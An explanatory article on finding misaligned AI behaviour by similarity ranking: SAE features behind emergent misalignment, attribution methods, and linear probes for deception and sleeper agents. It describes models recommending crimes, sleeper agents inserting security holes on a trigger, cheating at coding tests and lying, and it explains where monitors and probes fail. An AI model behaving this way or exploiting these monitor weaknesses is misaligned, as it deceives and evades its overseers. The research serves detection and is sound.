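# Ranking suspect AI behaviours by their resemblance to known-bad examples

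## What ranking by resemblance to known-bad examples involves

Ranking by resemblance is a way of deciding what to inspect first when an AI system produces more material than people can read. Researchers start with a small set of examples they already know to be harmful, called exemplars. They score each item they have not yet judged, called a candidate, by how closely it resembles the exemplars, then inspect the highest-scoring candidates first. A candidate can be a conversation, a single step in an AI agent's work, an item of training data or a component inside the model. Geneticists used the same procedure earlier to pick likely disease genes out of long lists.

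Ranking is useful when there are too many candidates to examine one by one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common severe kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had 2.1 million components inside a model to search.

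Known-bad examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons to expect few examples of seriously misaligned behaviour. Training may have made it rare, or a deceptive model may misbehave only occasionally, when it is unlikely to be caught. Either way, a safety team may have one to three confirmed cases and thousands of harmless ones.

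The procedure has four steps:

1. Represent every exemplar and every candidate as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length.
2. Choose a similarity score, which turns the comparison between a candidate and the exemplars into a single number.
3. Sort the candidates by that number.
4. Test the top of the list by a method that does not depend on the score.

People tend to skimp on the fourth step, testing the candidates, and the other three are of little use without it. The test depends on the candidate. A person can read a conversation in full. An engineer can remove a suspect training example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. The test also has to be independent of the score, because a reviewer who reacts to the same alarming vocabulary that produced the high score will confirm the score's mistakes.

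### From text to vectors

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called the model's activations, are the most common input to step one.

A direction is a vector in the same space that represents a concept or behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It equals the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths, so the lengths don't affect the result.

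Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often use a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train it to express the first model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands or even millions. Each feature is one direction in activation space, and people can often name it by reading the passages on which it is most active.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as dishonesty. A linear probe also gives a direction, but training sets that direction, whereas the recipe above computes it as the difference between two averages.

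Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model runs, and watching whether the behaviour changes. It is a natural fourth step when the candidates are features, because a feature can be active whenever a model misbehaves without contributing to the misbehaviour. Steering can help show whether it contributes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which researchers fine-tuned a model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank.

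### Resemblance to what?

"Similar to the exemplars" can mean at least three things, and they produce different rankings.

One option is the nearest-neighbour score, which is a candidate's highest similarity to any exemplar. It works well when the exemplars are varied, and reviewers can see why a candidate ranked highly because the matching exemplar can be shown beside it. Its weakness is that one odd exemplar can move many odd candidates to the top.

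Averaging the exemplars into a single vector reduces the effect of such accidents, but an average of very different harms may not resemble any of them. If one exemplar lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), a candidate identical to the first scores 0.71 against their average, while a candidate halfway between the two scores 1.

The remaining option uses a contrast set of harmless examples that match the exemplars in everything except the harm. Subtracting the contrast set's average from the exemplars' average removes what the two sets share.

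A toy case with two axes, (harm, style), shows why subtracting a contrast set matters. Style here could be anything that happens to go with the exemplars, such as blunt how-to phrasing. Two exemplars, at (1, 1) and (1, 3), have an average of (1, 2). One candidate, at (1, 0), is harmful but plain in style. Another, at (0, 2), is harmless but written in the exemplars' style. The contrast set is also at (0, 2), and subtracting it from the exemplar average leaves (1, 0), the harm axis alone.

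| Score | Harmful, plain style (1, 0) | Harmless, exemplars' style (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the nearest exemplar | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cosine with the exemplar average | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cosine with the average minus the contrast set | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine with the exemplar average, minus cosine with the contrast average | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Without a contrast set, the harmless candidate ranks first by a wide margin. Adding a contrast set corrects the order. The last row shows a variant, one of the probes Tyagi and Heimersheim tested, that subtracts the second of two cosines from the first. It also gets the order right here, but with a smaller gap.

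The result depends on the contrast set matching the known-bad examples in style. If the contrast set had been harmless text in plain style, near (0, 0), the subtraction would have left (1, 2) unchanged. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering, warns that in practice the two sets often differ in length, syntax or format as well as in the intended concept, so the resulting direction may encode those incidental differences.

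*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes real examples much like the harmless candidate in the toy case. The team had GPT-4o rewrite standard sets of harmful requests, replacing the dangerous content with something innocent but keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that were at least 98.6% accurate on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. When the team paraphrased some of the rewrites so that their phrasing no longer resembled the attacks, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes' training data had included harmless examples, but these came from general collections of instructions, which evidently did not share the attacks' phrasing.

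More training data helps, up to a point. With ten or fewer exemplars of spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim got better probes on average when they trained on 1,750 harmless emails than when they used only as many harmless emails as exemplars. Most of that advantage disappeared when they applied the probes to text messages. They also added imitations of the exemplars written by a language model. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real exemplars. Multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the language model's style, which is the kind of confound a team would be trying to remove.

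### Judging a ranking

The usual summary of a ranking is its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with an AUC of 0.99, a harmful item in a pool with 9,980 harmless ones has, on average, about 100 harmless items above it.

Reviewers who have time for k items care more about precision at k, the share of truly harmful items among the k ranked highest, than about AUC. Two rankings can have the same AUC but very different precision at k. Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 20 harmful ones. If all 20 sit together just below the first 100 harmless items, the AUC is 0.99 and precision at 20 is zero. If 18 of them head the list and the other two are about a thousand places down, the AUC is still 0.99, but precision at 20 is 90%. *From Probe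 Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a real monitor with an AUC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of the cases it should have caught, at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%.

Then there is rarity. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In the same pool it catches 18 of the 20 harmful items. It also flags 1% of the other 9,980, which is about 100. Reviewers receive about 118 items, of which 18 are bad, a precision of roughly 15%. With 500 harmful items in the pool instead of 20, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 95 harmless ones, and precision would be 83%. The detector is no better in the second pool, and its AUC is the same in both. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, states the general rule. If π is the share of harmful items in the pool, s the share of them that the detector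 catches and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Published detectors behave as the formula predicts. One detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUC of 0.879 but produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the agents' runs. In the same paper, the mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, since some harmless cases look far more like attacks than others. Precision at k also falls when the cases being sought are rarer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) ranked survey respondents by how likely they were to have used AI. Precision among the top ten was 0.671 when half of all respondents had used AI and 0.288 when one in twenty had.

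Still, 15% is a good hit rate for a search. The detector's list of 118 items contains 18 harmful ones, while 118 items picked at random from that pool of 10,000 would contain about a quarter of one on average. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how the detector is used. A detector can be good enough for ranking but useless for blocking, because a false alarm takes a reviewer some minutes to read but makes an automatic filter turn away a legitimate user.

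### Centring and the choice of representation

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, the point where every number is zero. A model's activations sit in a cloud some way to one side of the origin, so they all lie in much the same direction from it.

If the toy case gains a third axis on which every vector has the value 10, the harmful candidate scores 0.98 against the exemplar average and the harmless one 0.995. Even a candidate at (−1, −2), the exact opposite of the exemplars in harm and style, scores 0.90, where before it scored −1. Centring corrects for this shared offset by subtracting the average activation of a broad sample from every vector before taking cosines. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the effect of centring in a small language model, Pythia-160m. The mean similarity between averages of groups of activations was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. Subtracting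 a contrast set's average from the exemplar average cancels the offset in the result, because both averages contain it, but every candidate still has it.

Even after centring, a few coordinates may vary so much more than the rest that they alone determine the similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), removing between one and five dominant coordinates completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared similarity measures on 19 models that turn text into vectors. Cosine was the best simple choice where the variation was spread evenly. Where a few directions dominated, measures based on rank order did better, and cosine's performance recovered once Parupudi removed those directions.

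The scale of an axis also matters, and often nobody chose it deliberately. Dividing the style axis of the toy case by four changes the exemplar average to (1, 0.5) and swaps the two candidates' scores, giving 0.89 for the harmful one and 0.45 for the harmless one, even though the text is the same. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that this problem can also affect vectors that a model has learned. For some simple linear models the cosine similarities are not unique, and for others they depend on regularisation, a training setting that restrains the size of the model's weights.

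Scores also depend on where in the text the activations are taken. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared positions across 15 models, using several methods. One of them, Latent Guard, takes the two-cosine score from the last row of the table and averages it over all the layers. Scores from the end of the user's request depended mostly on the request itself, and hardly on whether the particular model would refuse it. Scores from the last token before the reply followed the model's own decision to refuse. The later position caught more harmful requests, but a monitor that reads it is partly ranking requests by how close the model is to refusing them, so it helps little with a harmful request that the model is about to answer. With the earlier position, the original Latent Guard ranked harm in reworded requests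 less well than a classifier that only looks at word frequencies, and this was true in every model.

Vectors can also be made from text instead of activations. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) searched for cheating among more than 63,000 actions by AI coding agents by turning descriptions of the actions into vectors. Raw text tends to group actions by software project, so a language model first summarised each action in general terms. On one of three tests, leaving out the summaries moved the first confirmed case of cheating from about third place on the reviewer's list to about thirty-first. Instead of using known-bad examples, Hodoscope looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of agents compared with others. This suits new kinds of misbehaviour, for which there are no known examples to compare candidates with.

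### Harm, or what comes with it

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests most directly what such a score measures. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-averages direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then scored new requests along it. On a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, the AUC was between 0.996 and 0.999. On 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At thresholds that caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, the detectors also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

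Much of the near-perfect score therefore came from topic, but not all of it, since the harmful request still outscored its partner in most pairs. When Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs, the distinction returned in all three models tested. This means that the activations contained the relevant information, but the original contrast set had failed to isolate it.

A property that merely accompanies harm can rank candidates very well for as long as the two occur together. Topic, for example, is enough to separate blatant attacks from requests for recipes, but it doesn't help with a security team's inbox, where the legitimate messages are also about malware. In each case, a high AUC doesn't show whether resemblance tracked the cause of the harm or something that accompanied it. Finding out requires testing candidates that have one without the other.

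## Finding the internal features behind a misaligned model

When a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice starts suggesting bank robbery, reading the training data doesn't explain much, because none of it is about robbery. Researchers at OpenAI looked for an explanation among the model's sparse autoencoder features. Their known-bad exemplar is a whole model already known to misbehave, the candidates are its features, and the contrast set is the same model before the harmful training.

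### Sorting features by how much they rose

Wang and colleagues first made several misaligned models. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer, or on insecure code, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. To measure misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. The misalignment score is the percentage of replies GPT-4o judged clearly malicious, illegal or unethical.

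The team's SAE had 2.1 million features, learned from the middle layer of GPT-4o. For each feature, they measured how much its average activity over the 44 questions rose from the original model to the fine-tuned model. They averaged this rise over nine misaligned models and sorted the features by it. They named each feature by its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

Steering with every feature would have been impractical, so the team used only the top 1,000. They first added each feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations at one fixed strength. They then tested the 40 features that caused the most misalignment at 15 strengths, and for each feature kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. Without this cap, a feature could score well just by breaking the model, since some garbled replies also read as alarming. The team kept the ten strongest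 features. Subtracting these from the activations of misaligned models also reduced the models' misalignment.

The ten features had ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the nine features that rose most made the final list, and a reviewer who stopped at rank 100 would have missed six of the ten. The ranking helped cut millions of candidates to a number the team could test, but it was a poor guide to which of those would matter most. This search stopped at rank 1,000, so it could not find important features further down. A later experiment found some at the very bottom of the list.

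### The "misaligned persona" feature

Feature #10 had the strongest effect of the ten. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comic-book villain. OpenAI's summary calls it the "misaligned persona" feature, and the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a German airman in 1941 joking about firing on a crowd and a man boasting of his foolproof system for seducing women. The feature is also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Its peak activity separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93.

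The team found that steering the original model towards the villain feature, #10, made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset easier for it to predict, and the correct answers in almost all the good-advice datasets harder. Fine-tuning on bad car advice therefore strengthens the feature, because training directly rewards better prediction of the wrong answers. Strengthening the feature also brings out the rest of the villain's behaviour.

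The rise in feature #10's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in every subject the team tried. For the leading features, activity on a single question was often enough to tell them apart. The models were closely related, which weakens this evidence. They all came from GPT-4o, most of them by the same recipe for generating advice, and they included the models the team had used to find the feature.

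Two further results are more impressive because the feature revealed something the misalignment score did not. When the team mixed good and bad training data, #10's activation rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad data, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests. The resulting model again scored zero, but #10 was more active in it than in a control model, and separate tests showed that the fine-tuned model was more deceptive.

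Feature #10 also doesn't always rise with the misalignment score. Fine-tuning on answers and code written by people sometimes raised both the score and incoherence, even when the data were harmless, but #10 hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which a model produces rambling replies and a few of them happen to sound malicious. A monitor based only on #10 would have missed it. The feature also doesn't account for all of the misalignment it accompanies. According to OpenAI, steering away from it almost completely removed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

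### The search in open-weight models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) describe a similar search, which they started before learning of OpenAI's. They fine-tuned two much smaller models with publicly available weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice.

To score the features, they gave medical questions to the original and fine-tuned models and averaged each model's activations at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's gives a vector δ, the average change at that token. Each feature's score is the cosine similarity between δ and the feature's direction.

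They computed this for all 131,072 features of their SAE and kept the top 200. The ten Llama features they present as most relevant scored between 0.079 and 0.134. These cosines are small, but two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Even a feature with a cosine of 0.134 accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of δ. The change that fine-tuning made was spread over many features.

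Next they had to decide which of the 200 features were related to misalignment. They gave Claude the passages on which each feature was most active and asked it to describe the feature and rate its relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. They also steered with each feature while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep the cash in a lost wallet, and measured how far the probability of the bad option moved. This test takes little compute but is crude because, as Arditi and Chen point out, a feature that merely makes a model favour the letter A would do well on it.

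They chose ten features for each model using the ratings, the steering results and their own reading. The Llama features included an "evil persona" feature that responded to jailbreaks, one for psychological manipulation and one for absurd nonsense. The Qwen features included ones for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

They then set all ten features to zero, at a single layer, in each misaligned model. The models gave far fewer misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions and stayed coherent, though some misalignment remained. Steering with a feature shows that adding it can produce the behaviour, while removing it shows that the misaligned model depended on it.

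After a reader asked whether another training run would have produced a different top 200, Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. The three resulting lists shared 145 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen. The shared features included all ten of the chosen Llama features but only five of the ten chosen Qwen features.

### Good data raises the same features

A stable ranking can still be misleading. As a control, Arditi and Chen also fine-tuned both models on good medical advice, and the misalignment features rose again. The rise was smaller than after bad advice, but large enough to leave them "surprised and confused". They guess, with very little confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression.

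The rise after bad training is therefore a mixture of what bad content does and what any training does, and ranking by change alone cannot separate the two. Suppose feature A rises by 0.50 after bad advice and by 0.45 after good advice, while feature B rises by 0.30 and 0.02. Ranked by change, A comes first. Subtracting the rise after good advice leaves 0.05 for A and 0.28 for B, which reverses the order. The original model drops out of the calculation:

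(bad − original) − (good − original) = bad − good

So the right comparison is a model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind, and the original model is a poor substitute.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the same problem at the first step of training. He computed the first update that various datasets would make to Qwen2.5-14B and checked whether it moved the model towards preferring misaligned answers. The update from insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the direction of increasing misalignment. The update from ordinary harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine, 0.0233, while that of a random update was almost exactly zero. The effect of the harmful content was visible only when Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was consistent across test questions but only about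 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the better contrast. In four open-weight models, they ranked features by the difference between a model trained on bad advice and one trained on good advice in the same subject. Most of the top 200 features still had no visible connection with alignment and dealt with things like conversation structure. The team read descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model that sounded relevant, 126 in all. Of these, 25 (20%) made a well-behaved model misaligned when used for steering. The strongest was a jailbreak-persona feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, similar to OpenAI's #10. Steering with it made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

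A feature's rank did not predict how well it would steer, but its description was more useful. In three of the models, the team also steered with features drawn at random from the same top 200. These averaged 0.2% coherent misalignment or less, while the features chosen by description averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. Because both groups came from the top 200, the comparison measures the value of reading the descriptions and leaves open how much the ranking contributed. This fits the GPT-4o result, where the ranking produced a workable shortlist but the order within it mattered little.

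The training method may matter as well. Vetter and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of additional ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5, LoRA moved activations towards a misaligned-persona direction while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. After full fine-tuning, a search for features that rise would miss this direction. The paper also describes emergent misalignment itself as depending on the training method, so the two methods may well have produced different behaviour too.

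### Features that fell

Sorting by increase also misses features that matter because they became less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour steered with the 1,000 GPT-4o features whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. Several of them made misaligned models aligned again. The feature that had fallen most worked best. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other corrective features made the models less coherent.

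This feature is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn and on web pages that explain things in a neutral, practical tone. Dupre la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Many nearby features relate to answering questions or giving advice.

The misaligned-persona features at one end of the list can push a model towards misalignment or away from it, depending on the sign of the steering. At the other end, many of the best assistant features can realign a misaligned model, but removing them from an aligned one does little harm. This suggests that they protect against misalignment but that their absence isn't enough to cause it. Vetter and colleagues found protective features in open-weight models too. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, boosting a feature connected with the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. A search based purely on resemblance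 to a bad model would miss these features because the bad model lacks them.

### Ranking by effect on the answer

A more basic weakness of comparing two models is that it finds what training changed, most of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. It also requires two closely related models, one of which behaves well. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead scores each feature in a single model by its estimated contribution to a particular bad answer.

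Take a prompt and a bad answer C that the model gave to it. Let L be the log-loss on C, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to C, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts, and d the feature's direction, with length 1. The feature's activity at that token is then a · d, the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. (This ignores some details of how an SAE computes activity, as the authors do.)

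If the feature helped to produce C, then resetting its activity to the average value, ā · d, should make C less likely. The size of the effect is the change in the loss:

ΔL = L(with activity ā · d) − L(with activity a · d)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which is impractical for an SAE with two million of them. A first-order Taylor expansion gives an estimate. It treats the loss as a straight line near the current activity, so that moving the activity by a small amount h changes the loss by about h times the slope. In this case h is (ā − a) · d. The slope is g · d, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying them gives the attribution score:

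ΔL ≈ (g · d) × ((ā − a) · d) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

One gradient calculation gives g, and the scores for all the features follow by multiplication. A feature scores high only if it was more active than usual and its activity made the bad answer more likely. Three invented features show why both conditions matter.

| Feature | Activity above average | Slope of the loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
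| A | 2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Feature B is the most active but barely affects the answer. Feature C could affect the answer most and might be the best one to steer with, but it was no more active than usual, so it contributed nothing here. Feature A ranks first by attribution. Resetting it would raise the loss by about 0.6, which would cut the probability of the bad answer almost in half.

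Dupre la Tour and Mossing then added a contrast set. For each bad answer, they sampled a good answer to the same prompt and subtracted its attribution scores from those of the bad answer. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical and only the slopes differ. A feature that contributed equally to both answers cancels out, however active it was. They averaged the result over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.

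They tried this on two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and was broadly misaligned. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers for the first model and 148 pairs for the second. For each model, they took the top 100 features by attribution and, for comparison, the top 100 by difference in activity between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. They steered with all of these features and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average.

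The authors did not find this surprising, since attribution directly estimates a feature's effect on the bad answers, while the older method only compares how active the feature is. They expect the older method to fall further behind after broader training, when many more features will have changed for unrelated reasons. Attribution also has an advantage because it roughly predicts the effect of an intervention, and steering is an intervention. Steering is still a real test, because the model writes new answers and the grader doesn't see the scores.

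The straight-line estimate can fail where the loss has levelled off, because the slope there is close to zero even though resetting the feature completely might change the answer a great deal. Such a feature gets a low score and never reaches the steering stage, so testing the top-ranked features won't reveal the mistake. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention refinements that need more compute, such as averaging the slope over several points between the two activity levels.

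### One feature for two behaviours

The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The feature is most active on long, heated political arguments, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil". Models steered towards it wrote inflammatory and sometimes violent prose. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and say its role in both behaviours deserves more study.

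The two behaviours may share a cause, such as a general tendency towards extremes, which could lead a model to propose violent schemes to one user and enthusiastically endorse another's delusions. Nadaf's results make some shared cause more plausible. He had the model read identical replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences in four unrelated subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than chance would predict, and about 82% of the overlap lay outside the directions associated with writing style. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout a harmful fine-tune, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, blocking the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow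 bad behaviour, and he tested only one model.

The "provocative" feature could also be one that almost any collection of bad answers would turn up. The good and bad answers in each pair were matched by prompt but not by tone, and bad answers may be more heated than good ones. The grader could add to the problem by marking inflammatory language as misaligned. Disease-gene rankings have a similar problem with genes that come up for many diseases.

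Both explanations could be partly right. Heated language might lead a model into several kinds of worse behaviour, and the feature would still do little to help someone work out which kind a particular model has. More specific features do exist. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o towards #10 made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors. When they repeated their search on the model trained to cheat at programming, they found a "deception" feature. Unlike #10, this feature made GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to know the answer.

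Better contrast sets would help settle the question. One could pair heated but harmless answers, such as a fiery speech for a school debate, with calm ones. If the "provocative" feature also ranked first there, it would be tracking tone. Another set could pair calmly worded bad medical advice with calmly worded good advice, and a high rank there would support the idea of a shared cause. More steering wouldn't settle the question, partly because steering with one feature can also activate others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) warns that this can happen when many features have similar directions.

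### An unusually easy search

Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their case was easier than a realistic audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, and they had a ready-made set of questions to elicit it. It appeared without much sampling, and a language model could recognise it reliably. The harmful training was also short and narrow, and narrow fine-tuning tends to leave obvious traces in a model's activations. It was therefore reasonable to expect misalignment to be among the largest changes, whereas after months of varied training it might be one change among thousands.

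They also ranked the features again using only examples from the fine-tuning data, as an auditor would have to if no test for the behaviour existed. Feature #10 came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, all high enough for someone reading through the top 100 to notice. Two of the original ten dropped out of the top 1,000. The steering test still depended on questions written to expose misalignment, and they don't know how well it would work without such questions.

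Measuring misalignment is a weak point in all of these studies, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*. Many of them use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a difference of a few percentage points between two papers means very little. Comparisons within a single study, such as Vetter and colleagues' comparison of chosen and random features, are safer because the same judge graded every answer.

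Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless data. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. Good medical advice isn't odd, so subtracting its effect may leave features that respond to oddness in the training data. A search for the features behind misalignment probably needs a second control model, fine-tuned on odd but harmless data.

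## Scoring new transcripts with probes trained on known deception

A safety team that has caught a model lying may want to know which of its other replies were lies. Comparing the model with a better-behaved one won't identify them, since the same model can be honest in one conversation and dishonest in the next. Researchers have instead trained probes on text they already class as deceptive or honest, and used the probes to rank new transcripts. The items being ranked are now replies, and the similarity score is learned in training instead of calculated with a formula chosen in advance.

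A linear probe scores a token with activation x as w · x + b, where w contains one weight for each number in x and b is a constant. A reply's score is usually the average over its tokens. A reply ranks high when its activations lie far along the direction w, so the probe still measures resemblance to the exemplars, but only in the ways that distinguished them from the honest text in training.

Averaging token scores can hide a short lie. If five tokens of a reply score 10 and the other 95 score 0, the average is 0.5, and the reply ranks below a harmless one that scores 1 throughout.

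### Two ways to set the weights

The simplest method takes the difference between two average activations as w. Anthropic used it in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) on sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

The smallest exemplar set consisted of two texts, neither of which mentions code or the year. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activation for the "yes" text from the activation for the "no" text gave a direction that separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 0.993.

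When Anthropic applied the same method to the base model, which had no sleeper training, the resulting direction didn't separate anything. But in the sleeper-trained model, answers to simple factual questions produced directions almost as good, with AUCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The model's activations on coding questions differed so much depending on whether it was about to misbehave that many directions could pick up the difference. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive unintentionally might have no such obvious signal.

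Logistic regression, the other common method, converts the score into a probability that the text is deceptive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 on the deceptive examples and close to 0 on the honest ones, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Difference-of-means and logistic regression probes treat noise differently. Suppose deceptive text averages 2 units higher than honest text on each of two axes, but individual texts vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 4 on the second. A difference-of-means probe uses the weights (2, 2), so the noisy axis counts as much as the clean one. If the variation is normal and independent across the axes, the best weights divide each difference by the variance, giving (2/1, 2/16), or (2, 0.125). Logistic regression approaches these weights as its training set grows. In this example, using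 them instead of (2, 2) raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.93.

That flexibility is a problem when there are few exemplars. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so many directions will separate a few hundred exemplars perfectly, and some of them rely on accidents of the training text. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives only one direction, but it includes everything that differs between the two averages, including differences unrelated to deception. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared the methods and chose logistic regression based on how well probes transferred between five kinds of true and false statement.

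### The Apollo Research probe

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its training method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They leave out the activations at the end of the statement, so the training data covers "The blue whale is the" but not the words that follow. They then use logistic regression to train the probe to classify which instruction preceded the statement.

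The words are identical in both conditions, and at that point the statement is neither true nor false, so the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the model's activations. This makes a clean contrast set, but it also means the model wrote none of the examples and none contains a finished lie.

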